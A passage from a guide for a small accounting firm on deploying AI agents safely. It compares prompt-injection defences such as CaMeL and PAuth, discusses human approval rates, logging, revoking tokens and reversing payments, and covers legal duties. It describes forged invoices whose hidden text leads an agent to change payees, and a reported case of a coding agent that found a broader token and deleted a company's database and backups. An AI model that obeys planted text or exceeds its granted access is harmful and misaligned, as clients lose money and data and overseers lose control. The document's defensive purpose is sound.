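Such rules also block a lot of legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, with no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL finished 49. In 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger model would probably do better on these. The rules caused most of the remaining 26 failures. In the banking tasks, which are closest to Corran's work, CaMeL finished 6 of 16.

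Other measurements also show that CaMeL's rules reduce task completion, though the figures differ. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the rules halves the share of banking tasks completed. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% for the whole benchmark. The reduction may be larger in bookkeeping than in most work, because a bookkeeping agent mostly copies values from documents that outsiders wrote.

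Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think such comparisons are unfair to CaMeL and similar designs. They accept that fixed rules can reduce completed tasks by up to 30%, but say the unprotected agents in these tests get full credit for actions that a real firm would make them ask about first. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore also count the approvals each agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, knows the rules in advance and plans around them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier system with the same kind of protection, and it completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

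CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so it can't easily express a rule about order, such as "search for duplicates before creating a bill". Nikolaou and colleagues extended it to check the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs, and to send a faulty plan back to the model for repair. In one test, the extension caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that the extension works as designed but is little evidence of how often such plans occur.

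CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that changes a marker only if an account balance is above a certain level. CaMeL labels the marker as secret if the program changes it but not if the program leaves it alone, even though an unchanged marker also reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a system whose tracking they showed to be correct with a computer-checked proof. In the banking tests, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its rules switched off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

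Browser work is harder to plan in advance because the agent doesn't know what the next screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts fixed plans to agents that operate a screen. Its average plan needed 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. Corran's browser work is mostly on tax portals, where its credentials are broadest, so fixed plans would be hardest to use there.

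### PAuth: deriving the permission from the task

CaMeL's rules can require an amount to come from a trusted source, but they don't specify what the amount should be. PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, uses the user's instruction to set the limit. The bank or other service that receives the request makes the check, so the protection works even if an attacker controls the agent.

The language model that translates the instruction sees no outside documents, so nobody can use them to plant instructions for it. It writes a short program. An ordinary program then extracts what Sharma and colleagues call a slice, which contains only the parts that determine the call in question: where the amount comes from, who receives it, and which conditions must hold first. Another ordinary program turns the slice into rules and checks each call against them.

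In one task, the user asks the agent to buy the cheapest item under $80 and pay for it. The instruction doesn't include the payment amount. The resulting rules allow a transfer only if the price is under $80, the shop has confirmed that the item is in the cart, and the amount equals the cart's total.

If the model's program breaks the permitted format three times in a row, PAuth approves nothing automatically and asks the user about each call. A faulty translation will therefore usually lead to an extra question for the user. It could let a wrong payment through only if the faulty rule happened to match that payment.

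PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks in the result reported earlier, but that depended on precise instructions. Many of the original tasks were vaguer, such as "check and update my rent payment", which didn't give the new amount. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 and asked the user about the other 29.

| Design | Ordinary tasks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, run by Nikolaou and colleagues | 49 of 97 finished | Not tested |
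| Garby and colleagues' agent, banking tasks only | About as many as CaMeL without its rules | Resisted in all but 2 of 1,296 runs |
| PAuth, original wording | 71 of 100 accepted without a question | All 634 altered calls blocked |
| PAuth, precise wording | 100 of 100 accepted without a question | All 634 altered calls blocked |

The PAuth rows aren't comparable with the CaMeL row because Sharma and colleagues replayed the correct steps for each task. This tests whether PAuth permits the right calls, but not whether an agent would have found them.

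### Requests that permit too much

Both designs trust the user's request. Tallam and Miller, of the company SentinelAI, point out that an attacker can tamper with the request given to CaMeL through phishing or a chat message. This could happen at Corran without anyone breaking in. Suppose a client emails a list of jobs, and a busy bookkeeper pastes the whole message into the agent with the words "please do what Sam asks below". The agent then treats everything in the email, including any hidden text, as her instruction.

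Ruth's launcher avoids this by letting her choose a task from a list instead of typing one. But Corran has to write a template for each kind of job, and a client's unusual request won't fit any of them.

An honest request can also be ambiguous. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to refund "the £240 that a customer paid by mistake", and two of the bakery's customers have recently paid £240. PAuth could derive a rule that allows a refund to whoever sent the first matching payment. The bank would correctly confirm who sent that payment, but the refund could still go to the wrong customer. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm.

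For tasks that depend on a document, they suggest that the agent look up the missing value before it submits the task. "Pay Dunmore's invoice" would become "pay Dunmore £900 at this account number", with the new details highlighted, and Ruth would confirm the new wording. But if the invoice is forged, she would be confirming the thief's account number, so the protection depends on whether she checks the number against another source.

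### How often people approve the wrong thing

Human approval can fail, like any other control, and some researchers have started to measure how often it does. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study, gives better evidence. It showed participants actions that went beyond what the agent needed for its task. Participants who approved actions as they came up accepted 96 of 238 such requests (40%). In a more automatic mode, the rate was 46%. Participants who had first written their own permission policy accepted 67%, but they saw prompts only for actions their policy had marked as "ask", so the higher rate doesn't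 prove that writing a policy made them careless.

The policies didn't help overall, though. In the first group of 94 participants, those who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up. Corran should have one person write and test its gateway rules instead of asking each bookkeeper to write her own.

If Ruth approved harmful requests at the 40% rate, and her agent proposed five a month, two would go through. The study didn't involve bookkeeping, and accountants may be more careful with clients' money than its participants were. But Ruth would be reviewing requests every day, and familiarity seems to make people less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through prompts they recognised and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

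Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear, and some reports had both problems. These reports help explain why reviews fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people file reports when something goes wrong.

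Requiring approval for more actions can therefore make a firm less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that safety is highest when the agent asks about only some of its actions. This is a simulation, so it doesn't show how many requests Ruth can handle, but Corran can find out by testing its own reviewers.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests how to check that reviewers read what they approve. The firm records how long each approval takes and how often the reviewer edits or rejects a proposal. It also plants proposals with serious mistakes and blocks them before they take effect. If Ruth approves 40 drafts in two minutes, the firm can tell from the time alone that she isn't reading them. A perfect score on a few planted errors can be misleading. A reviewer who misses one error in four still has about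 a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056), but almost no chance of catching 30 out of 30.

### Reviews that can catch a mistake

A reviewer needs few enough decisions to give each one proper attention. Suppose the agent enters 40 bills a month for each of 30 clients. Reviewing all 1,200 at one minute each takes 20 hours. If there are also 15 new suppliers and changes of bank details that month, a bookkeeper can spend ten minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours. Mistakes in those 15 are also the most likely to send money to a stranger. For the rest, she can check the large bills and a random sample.

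People make fewer decisions if they approve a whole plan, an option that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in existing research and products. They can also approve a document. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs, each of which would normally need approval. If the user confirms that the email is genuine, the agent can do all ten. But someone looking at the flour invoice doesn't see the white text that the model reads, so Corran's software should show staff the extracted text before the firm lets them approve documents this way.

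The reviewer also needs evidence that didn't come through the agent. If the agent misreads an invoice, its summary will match the draft bill. The reviewer can catch the misreading by opening the original invoice, but catching a forged invoice requires evidence that its sender couldn't have written, such as the delivery note or the bank's record of the last payment.

The approver should also not be the person who started the task. Ruth chose the client and the month, so she may well miss an error in either, and she wants the job finished. Shajari (2026) notes in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that firms have always relied on separation of duties, where no one person controls a whole transaction. He lists it, in the form of independent approval, among the few traditional safeguards that translate well to software.

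An approval can also go out of date. Shajari describes a system that approves and queues a trading order. The trading limit falls before the order goes out, but the queue still treats the order as approved. At Corran, a colleague might approve Friday's supplier payments on Tuesday, and on Wednesday somebody changes one supplier's account number. The gateway should store the payee, amount and account number she approved, compare them with the current details just before release, and ask her again if any has changed.

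### Controls where the money moves

Corran can start by letting the agent create drafts only. In Xero, a draft bill stays out of the accounts until someone approves it. Xero's permission to create bills also covers editing them, so an agent with that permission could approve its own draft unless the gateway blocks the change of status. If a ledger doesn't support drafts, the gateway can hold the request in a queue until a person releases it.

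Before anyone changes a supplier's or employee's bank details, a member of staff should call them on a number the firm had before the request arrived, because a number given in the request may belong to a thief. The caller should ask the supplier or employee to read out the account number, since a busy person may say yes to whatever is read to them. This works only if the agent can't edit the phone numbers, so the rule set blocks that too.

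Treasury services often let a firm have its bank require two people for each payment, one to prepare it and another to release it. If each person independently missed 40% of bad payments, 16% (0.4 × 0.4) would get past both. The benefit disappears if the second person assumes that the first has checked. Paying from a list of payees saved at the bank makes the second check easier, because changing an account number in the ledger doesn't change the saved payee, and a new payee stands out.

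A daily payment cap limits the loss when every other check fails. A thief can take at most roughly the cap multiplied by the number of payment days before someone notices. If the bakery seldom pays more than £4,000 a day, a £5,000 cap would limit the loss over three payment days to £15,000. The bank should enforce the cap, and no single login should be able to raise it.

Payroll is harder, because one submission pays everybody. If the provider lets one user prepare a pay run and another submit it, Corran should use that. Some US banks also let a business reject debits above a set amount, so the bakery could set a limit slightly above its usual payroll to stop a run with several invented workers. It would have to raise the limit before a busy December, or its real wages might bounce. The limit wouldn't stop someone from diverting Ana's wages, since the total stays the same, but the call to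 Ana protects against that.

The controls at the bank and the payroll provider still work when Corran's own systems fail, because they don't depend on the payment information in Corran's computers. Suppose an administrator makes a typo in the gateway's rules, and a hostile invoice then gets the agent to replace Dunmore's account number. The ledger accepts the change, and Corran's Friday payment list is wrong. The bank still requires the second person's login and phone, which the agent can't reach, and refuses any payment above the cap.

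| What goes wrong | Gateway rules | Two-person release at the bank | Daily cap at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden line asks for new bank details | Stop the change | Not needed | Not needed |
| The same, with a mistake in the gateway's rules | Allow the change | Stops the payment if the second person notices the new account | Limits the loss |
| The agent reads a £90 bill as £900 | Allow the draft | Stops the payment if the second person checks the invoice | Allows it |
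| A thief has a bookkeeper's bank login | Never see the payment | Stops the payment if the second person questions it | Limits the loss |

Two-person release stops working as a check if one person can use both logins. This can easily happen at a small client, where the owner may give Corran her security device to save time. The bakery's owner should keep the device and release the payments herself. She knows which suppliers delivered that week, and she can approve them from her phone in a few minutes.

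## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Some harmful changes will get past every check because a reviewer misses them or no rule covers them. Corran then has to find out what the agent did, cut off its access and repair what it can.

### What a log must contain

Suppose the dental practice complains one Monday that its ledger shows a bill as paid, although nobody paid it. Corran has to find out whether the agent marked the bill, and whether it made the same mistake in any of the other 29 ledgers it works in. For that, the firm needs one log covering every client, with an entry like this for each request:

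```
run            2026-10-05-017, started by Ruth
agent          Corran ledger agent, version 12
client         Mill Lane Dental
time           09:14:22
request        match bank line to bill 2208
before         bill 2208 unpaid
after          bill 2208 paid
prompted by    bank line of 2 October, £240
gateway        allowed, amounts agree
approved by    nobody
ledger reply   accepted
```

The run number lets Corran list everything else the agent did in that run. The version matters because a bad update could have affected every run since. Staff need the old value to restore the record, and the ledger's reply shows whether the request took effect. The log should also include requests that only read data, or the firm won't know whose information the agent has seen. It should leave out passwords and tokens, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

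The ledgers keep logs too, but Corran can't rely on them alone. According to Intuit's *Use the audit log in QuickBooks Online*, nobody can switch the QuickBooks log off, and it keeps events for two years. It covers sign-ins, edits to suppliers and employees, and payroll submissions. But Intuit says changes made by a connected app appear under "System Administration", the label QuickBooks also uses for its own automatic changes, such as recurring expenses.

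Client Hub's *QuickBooks Online Audit Log*, a help page from an app maker, says instead that such changes appear under the user who set up the connection, and recommends creating a dedicated user for the app. Corran can find out which is right by having its agent change one record in a test company.

Sage Intacct's *Use an Audit History report* describes a log that records the user who made each change, the value of each field before and after, and whether the change was made on screen, through a software connection or by the system itself. Xero made its records harder to collect in May 2026, when it retired an interface through which software could read users' activity and the history of period locks, according to its *Changes to the API*.

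Even a good ledger log can't identify who made a change if staff and agents share a login. Suppose Ruth, a colleague and a browser agent all sign in to QuickBooks as Ruth. The log shows changes by Ruth in the bakery's books and the dentist's books within the same minute, but not which of the three made them. Intuit's *How clients and accountants view the audit log* explains that a client sees which firm made a change, while colleagues at the firm see which employee made it. With a shared login, Corran therefore sees little more in the log than the client does.

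### Cutting off access, in order

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had run into a credential problem during a routine task, searched unrelated files and found a token with far broader permissions.

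The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. It also reports that the company eventually recovered the data. No person could have stopped that agent in time, so Corran needs limits that work before anyone notices a problem. Cutting off access prevents further harm, and the firm should do it in this order:

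1. Stop the run. Ruth ends it in the launcher, which closes the agent, its helpers and the broker. If a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, Corran needs to know in advance how to stop it at night.
2. Revoke the refresh token. The vendor usually has to do this because its software holds the token.
3. Remove the app's connection in each client's ledger. In Xero, a user with the Advisor role does this under "Connected Apps" in the organisation's settings, according to MineralTree's *How to Remove Connected Apps in Xero*, a help page from a payments software company. This step doesn't depend on the vendor.
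4. End browser sessions. Someone signs the agent's account out on every device, because closing the window can leave the session cookie behind.
5. Change every password the agent could have read, using a computer it can't reach. Then check each ledger for unfamiliar users and connected apps.

Changing the password, which many people would do first, may not stop software that already has a token. But if a thief has the password, one colleague should end the sessions and change the password while another deals with the tokens.

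At two minutes per client, Corran needs an hour to remove the connections by hand for 30 clients and five hours for 150. It should keep a list of every connection and start with those where the agent can change bank details.

The vendor could remove Xero connections faster with a program, but should do so before revoking the tokens. In *List organisations & disconnect organisations via developer portal*, a thread on Xero's ideas forum, a developer reported that they could not remove connections whose tokens had expired.

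Deleting a client from the vendor's product may not disconnect the client's accounts. Composio, which connects agents to other companies' software, warns that deleting an account from its service doesn't revoke the tokens at the system that issued them (Composio, 2026). It tells customers to revoke the tokens before deleting the account, and says some systems offer no way to revoke them. Corran should ask whether its vendor relies on a service like this.

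A server can report success in reply to a revocation request without revoking the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to report success even when they receive an invalid token, such as one with a missing character. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the software must assume that the token still works. The vendor can check by trying to get a new access token with the old refresh token, which the server should refuse.

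Some Xero apps have no refresh token to revoke. An app built for a single organisation uses its identifier and secret to get each new access token, so to stop it, the vendor has to replace the secret or Corran has to remove the connection. If the developer changes the settings of a custom connection, an older type of app, Xero deactivates the connection until a user authorises it again.

### What keeps working until the token expires

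Revoking a refresh token stops renewals, but the current access token may still work. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, because ledgers check access tokens in different ways. Some look up each token in a central record, so they can reject it as soon as the record changes. Others issue tokens that contain all the information needed to check them, and may accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked.

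Business systems differ in whether a firm can end an access token early. Zoho's *Revoke OAuth tokens* says revoking a refresh token also ends every access token made from it. Visma's *Token Revocation* says access tokens cannot be revoked there. Saxo Bank's *How can I invalidate an access refresh token* says the bank's tokens keep working for their full life, typically 20 minutes, even after the customer disconnects the app.

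According to Intuit, one request in QuickBooks revokes the access token and removes the app's permissions. This suits an emergency but not the end of every normal run, because the client would have to approve the app again. Corran should assume that a copied Xero access token could work for its full 30 minutes unless Xero confirms otherwise.

The broker can block Corran's own agent during those minutes, but not a thief who has copied the access token and sends requests straight to the ledger. After an incident, Corran should therefore check the ledger again once the last access token has expired.

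Forgotten connections can last for months or years. Crunchafi's tool for extracting accounting data typically stores a token for 90 days unless someone disconnects it, according to the help page *Disconnect Active Xero Connections*. Intuit's refresh tokens used to last indefinitely if software kept using them. They now have a five-year limit, and the first tokens with the ordinary accounting scope will expire in October 2028, according to Intuit's *Important changes to refresh token policy*.

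### What Corran can undo

The table lists the main kinds of harm, roughly from the easiest to repair to the hardest.

| Harm | Possible repair | Time limit | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ledger entry | Correct or reverse it | Easiest before the month closes | Payments and decisions based on it |
| Wrong pay run, not yet sent | Cancel or correct it | The payroll provider's cut-off | Late wages |
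| Wrong US bank transfer over ACH | Ask for a reversal | Five banking days after settlement | Money the recipient has withdrawn |
| Wrong wire or instant payment | Ask the recipient's bank to return it | Act at once | Usually the whole loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Wrong tax return, already filed | File an amended return | Depends on the tax | Interest, penalties, a refund sent to a stranger |
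| Disclosed data | Ask the recipient to delete it | None | Whatever people have read or copied |

Ledger entries are the easiest to repair if the log holds the old values. Say the agent put 60 of the bakery's bills in the wrong category, and Ruth has since corrected five by hand. A fixed program can compare each bill's current category with the one the agent entered and restore the old category only where they match, which leaves Ruth's five corrections alone. Corran shouldn't ask the same agent to undo its work, since it may misunderstand the same thing again.

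Correcting the books doesn't recover money already paid. If the bakery has paid a duplicate bill, deleting the bill leaves the supplier with both payments. Corran also needs ledger backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, because otherwise the agent could delete both the ledgers and the backups needed to restore them.

ACH, the network that carries most US wages, strictly limits when payments can be reversed. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) permits a reversal if a payment went out twice, went to the wrong account or was for the wrong amount, or if a debit was taken too early or a credit paid too late. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* adds certain wage payments connected with an employee's departure.

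The reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement. *ACH Reversals*, a guide from the payments company Increase, says the sender must also act within 24 hours of noticing the error. If Ana's wages settled in a thief's account on Friday and she told Corran that day, the payroll provider would have until Saturday to send the reversal. If nobody noticed at first, the reversal would have to reach the thief's bank by the following Friday at the latest.

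A reversal request may fail even if it is made promptly. Under Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the receiving bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it if the account is short of funds. A thief will probably have emptied the account by then. An honest mistake is easier to fix, because a stranger who was paid Ana's wages may still have them in the account.

Reversing an overpayment can make things worse. Suppose the agent adds hours that Ana didn't work, and she receives $2,600 instead of $2,000. The reversal has to be for the same amount as the payment, so the provider must take back all $2,600 and send her $2,000 again. If she has already spent some of the money, her bank may refuse the reversal, and she would then have received $4,600. It may be simpler to agree with her to deduct the extra $600 from her next pay.

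Wages paid to an invented worker are harder to reverse. They went to the account the employer specified, in the amount it specified, so none of the permitted reasons for a reversal clearly fits. A provider also can't reverse wages just because the client's account couldn't cover them.

The receiving bank can return an improper reversal, and has up to 60 days to do so if a consumer complains. A sender that wilfully or recklessly misuses reversals for at least 500 payments, or for several totalling $500,000, risks a fine of up to $500,000. Corran therefore shouldn't let an agent send reversals in bulk to correct its own errors.

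After the five days, the sending bank can still ask for the money back. *2024 ACH* (2024), a bulletin on the network's rules, says that the sending bank may now ask for any reason, and that the receiving bank must report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days. The duty to reply began on 1 April 2025 and doesn't oblige the receiving bank to return any money.

Tax returns and disclosures are even harder to undo. An amended return corrects the figures, but it doesn't recall a refund that went to the wrong account. If the agent emails the dentist's payroll to the baker, she may agree to delete it, but she will still know the salaries she has read. Employees whose details were exposed can change their bank account numbers, but most can't change their Social Security numbers.

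### Estimating the damage

Corran can compare arrangements before an incident with a rough formula for the money it could lose:

```
D = C × K × V × (1 − q) × (1 − r)
```

- D is the expected loss.
- C is the number of clients the agent can reach.
- K is the number of harmful actions per client before the agent stops.
- V is the loss from each action.
- q is the chance that an approver catches a harmful action.
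- r is the share of the money that the firm recovers.

K is the agent's speed multiplied by the time until someone detects the problem, or the cap on its actions if there is one and it is smaller. If a time limit ends the run before anyone detects the problem, that limit replaces the detection time.

The figures in this example are invented. An agent works overnight through Corran's 40 payroll clients, using an administrator's login. Every two minutes it enters a wrong bank account for another employee, and its time limit is ten minutes per client, so K is 5. Each employee is due $2,000. Nobody reviews the changes, and the recipients withdraw the wages before anyone requests a reversal, so q and r are both zero.

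| Arrangement | C | K | q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-wide login | 40 | 5 | 0 | $400,000 |
| Token for one client | 1 | 5 | 0 | $10,000 |
| The same, with a cap of two changes | 1 | 2 | 0 | $4,000 |
| The same, with a reviewer who catches 80% | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | $800 |

The last figure, $800, is an average that no single incident would cost. If the reviewer judges the two changes independently, there is a 64% chance that she catches both, a 32% chance that she misses one and Corran loses $2,000, and a 4% chance that she misses both and it loses $4,000.

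Restricting the agent to one client reduces the estimated loss the most, dividing it by 40. The reviewer divides it by five and the cap by two and a half. The cap and the token also work at night, when Corran has no reviewer.

Recovery depends on how soon someone notices. If the wrong account belongs to a stranger who hasn't spent the money, r might be close to 1 in the first week and fall sharply once the reversal period has passed. A slow response can therefore increase the loss by both raising K and lowering r.

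### Where the estimate goes wrong

C depends on what the agent can reach. If the run for the bakery can also open the store of refresh tokens, or a browser signed in to the administrator's account, C is 40 again. If the agent can also bypass the gateway, the cap and the reviewer no longer apply, and the estimate returns to $400,000. The PocketOS agent reportedly found its powerful token in a file unrelated to its task, so Corran should search the run's folder and computer for other credentials before entering 1 for C.

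Separate runs can also fail together. If one faulty instruction causes errors in 40 single-client runs overnight, with an expected loss of $800 each, the total expected loss is $32,000. Running three clients first and checking the results before running the rest would limit the expected loss to $2,400 if the check finds the fault.

The reviewer may catch fewer than 80% of bad changes if the agent copies Ana's new account number from a forged form, because the entry will match the form. If the reviewer caught only 10% of such cases and nobody called Ana to check the number, the expected loss would rise from $800 to $3,600.

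The formula also leaves out losses that don't grow with each action. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry, reports that the PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours. A single command caused it, but customers' losses would have grown the longer the service was down.

Disclosed data fits the formula worst. One request for the bakery's payroll report can reveal the pay of all ten employees, so a cap of two changes doesn't limit the disclosure. Nobody can take the information back, so r is zero, and a salary that a colleague has read has no sensible V. Corran should instead count the people whose records a run can open, which is ten with the bakery's token and 400 with the firm-wide login. It can reduce the harm by removing Social Security and account numbers from reports before the agent reads them. If data is still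 disclosed, the firm may have to notify regulators and the people affected.

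## Duties to clients and who bears the loss

When an agent discloses a client's data or pays the wrong person, Corran has to know what legal duties the firm owed and who bears the loss. Some of this is settled law, but the rest depends on bank terms that are only weeks old or on questions lawyers still dispute.

### What the FTC requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. Its Safeguards Rule covers many businesses that handle people's financial information, including firms that prepare tax returns. The rule protects individuals who use a service for personal or household purposes, so it applies to the bakery owner's own tax papers but not the bakery company's ledger.

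The rule requires Corran to limit each authorised user to the customer information they need for their duties, and to log what users do. Giving an agent access to every client's return in a partner's tax software is hard to reconcile with the limit on access. Letting the agent share the partner's login would also defeat the purpose of the log.

The rule requires multi-factor authentication for "any individual" who uses the firm's systems, unless the person in charge of security approves an equivalent control in writing. An agent isn't an individual, so the wording leaves unclear what authentication an agent needs. Corran can reduce the uncertainty by documenting which controls replace the second factor, such as a token that gives access to one client's records for one run.

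A firm must also choose suppliers that can protect the data, require them by contract to do so, and reassess them periodically. The rule covers suppliers that receive customer information by providing services "directly" to the firm. That clearly includes the company that sells Corran its agent, but it may not include the company that runs the agent's language model, so Corran's contract should require the seller to impose the same duties on the model company.

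Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers, which probably include Corran, are exempt from some requirements, such as a written incident response plan. They still have to meet the requirements described above.

If someone acquires, without authorisation, unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers, the firm must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering the breach. The FTC's rule presumes that anyone who had unauthorised access also acquired the information, unless the firm has reliable evidence to the contrary. A log of every request to read data could provide that evidence. State laws also require firms to tell the people affected, often with no minimum number.

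### Tax information and outside AI providers

Section 7216 of the US tax code makes it a crime for a preparer to disclose tax return information knowingly or recklessly without permission. The usual maximum is a $1,000 fine and a year in prison. Section 6713 adds a civil penalty of $250 per disclosure, usually up to $10,000 a year, and doesn't require intent. If an agent quotes the dentist's return in a letter to the baker, Corran could owe a penalty even if nobody intended the disclosure.

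Sending a return to a model that another company runs may also be a disclosure, because the regulations define disclosure as making the information known to any person in any manner. A preparer may still share information with another preparer in the United States without the client's consent, and the definition of a preparer includes companies that provide auxiliary services, such as the makers of tax software. This permission doesn't cover services that involve "substantive determinations", which means analysing, interpreting or applying tax law.

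If Corran's agent copies totals from the bakery owner's papers into a draft return, that looks like an auxiliary service. If the agent also decides whether she can deduct the cost of a home office, it is applying tax law. A vendor could argue that tax software has always applied rules and that the preparer makes the determination when reviewing the draft. A critic could argue that the model is doing a junior preparer's work, and that sending that work to a junior preparer at another firm would require consent. The regulations predate these products and don't resolve the question.

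Corran can avoid this argument by getting the client's consent. The consent must be in writing, come before the disclosure, name the recipient and describe the information. It lasts one year unless it states another period. For a company's return, the consent can be part of the engagement letter, the contract between the firm and its client. For an individual's return, it must be a separate document in a prescribed form.

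Because the consent names the recipient, Corran has to know which company runs the model. If the vendor switches to another provider's model in March, the forms clients signed in January may name the wrong company.

The code of conduct of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US professional body for accountants, also restricts what members share with outside providers. Before disclosing confidential client information to a provider, a member must either get the client's specific consent or have a contract that requires confidentiality and reasonable assurance that the provider can maintain it. The member should also tell the client, preferably in writing, that the firm may use outside providers. The code makes an exception for administrative support such as software hosting. An agent that codes bills is doing bookkeeping, so Corran shouldn't rely on the exception.

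These rules cover different parts of the information Corran holds.

| Information | FTC Safeguards Rule | Sections 7216 and 6713 | AICPA confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery owner's personal tax papers | Applies | Apply | Applies |
| The bakery company's ledger | Doesn't apply to business clients | Apply to what Corran receives for the company's income tax return | Applies |
| Ana's wage record | Probably doesn't apply, since Ana isn't Corran's customer | Probably don't apply, since they concern income tax returns and not payroll returns | Applies, as the bakery's information |

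Ana's record may therefore be the least protected, even though it may contain her Social Security number and bank account details. State privacy and breach laws may provide some of the missing protection.

### What the IRS guidance leaves open

On 24 June 2026 the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which disciplines tax practitioners, published an alert applying Circular 230, the Treasury's existing rules for people who practise before the IRS, to the use of AI. Peck notes in a law review post, *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?*, that the alert creates no new duties specific to AI. Stromsem (2026) calls the alert "broad and general" in *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice*.

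According to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use*, practitioners must review everything an AI produces before it reaches a client or the IRS. Firms must train staff, document how they handle data, and vet outside AI tools before using them. They may put client data only into "secure, enterprise-approved" systems.

The most detailed account is Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*. Its publisher prepared it with the help of an AI tool, so anyone who needs exact wording should check the alert itself. It quotes a warning that a program may reuse one client's data to answer a question about another. Running the agent separately for each client addresses that risk. The account also explains that the people who run a firm can face discipline if, through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence,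 they fail to set up adequate procedures.

The alert barely clarifies how a firm may use an agent. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes the OPR as requiring that final decisions "always rest with qualified professionals". For a tax return, the preparer can meet this requirement by reviewing and filing it herself. It is unclear from the quotation whether she must also approve each of the hundreds of ledger entries behind the return. Thomson Reuters reads the alert as recommending AI as a support tool and not as a fully autonomous agent, but the company sells an AI support tool.

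According to Thomson Reuters and Current Federal Tax Developments, the alert cites sections 7216 and 6713 and warns against public AI systems. Neither source reports a test for when a firm needs a client's consent to use an AI provider, a ruling on whether such a provider counts as a preparer under the regulations, or a definition of "enterprise-approved". A firm could buy a business subscription with strong confidentiality terms and still need consent, because sending client data to the provider is a disclosure even if it is secure. Until the IRS addresses these questions, the cautious course is to get consent whenever an outside model will do more than copy or format figures on a tax return.

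In the alert, the OPR warned that billing for time that nobody spent may violate the ban on unconscionable fees, and that firms should pass on savings from AI. The AICPA publicly objected that this ignores the cost of software and training and the liability that firms carry. The Tax Adviser's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees* reports that the AICPA's chief executive, Mark Koziel, said the language was not authoritative, and that the AICPA is working with the IRS on clarifications. Whatever the outcome, Corran shouldn't bill two hours for a draft return that an agent prepared in ten minutes.

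The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version protect anyone's personal data, so they cover Ana's wages as well as the owner's tax papers. A firm that decides how to use the data is a controller and needs a written contract with any AI provider that processes it on the firm's behalf. A firm that runs payroll on the bakery's instructions is usually a processor and needs the bakery's authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as an AI provider. Controllers and processors must both keep the data secure. A controller must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and a processor must tell the controller without undue delay.

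### What the new bank terms change

Suppose the bakery's owner shares the password for her US business account with Corran, and Corran lets an agent use it. The agent reads a forged invoice and sends $9,000 to a thief. The bakery normally still owes the flour supplier the $9,000, although some US courts ask which of the two businesses could more easily have prevented the fraud. The owner then asks her bank for a refund.

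If the account is at Wells Fargo, the bank can cite the section on AI agents in its terms from 24 November 2026. According to the National Law Review, this section disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do and treats every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. In its own summary for customers, Wells Fargo writes only that it "may" treat such transactions as authorised.

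The terms also make it the customer's job to end an agent's authority. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report that draws on American Banker and Wired, the customer must keep proof that she withdrew the authority and show it if asked, and she remains liable until the bank has been told. A consultant at Wolters Kluwer asked what would happen if a customer could prove that she had told an agent to stop and it carried on anyway. On the terms as reported, notifying the bank matters more than instructing the agent. If Corran ever has to cut off an agent that can reach a client's bank account, it should have the client notify the bank at once and keep a copy of the notice.

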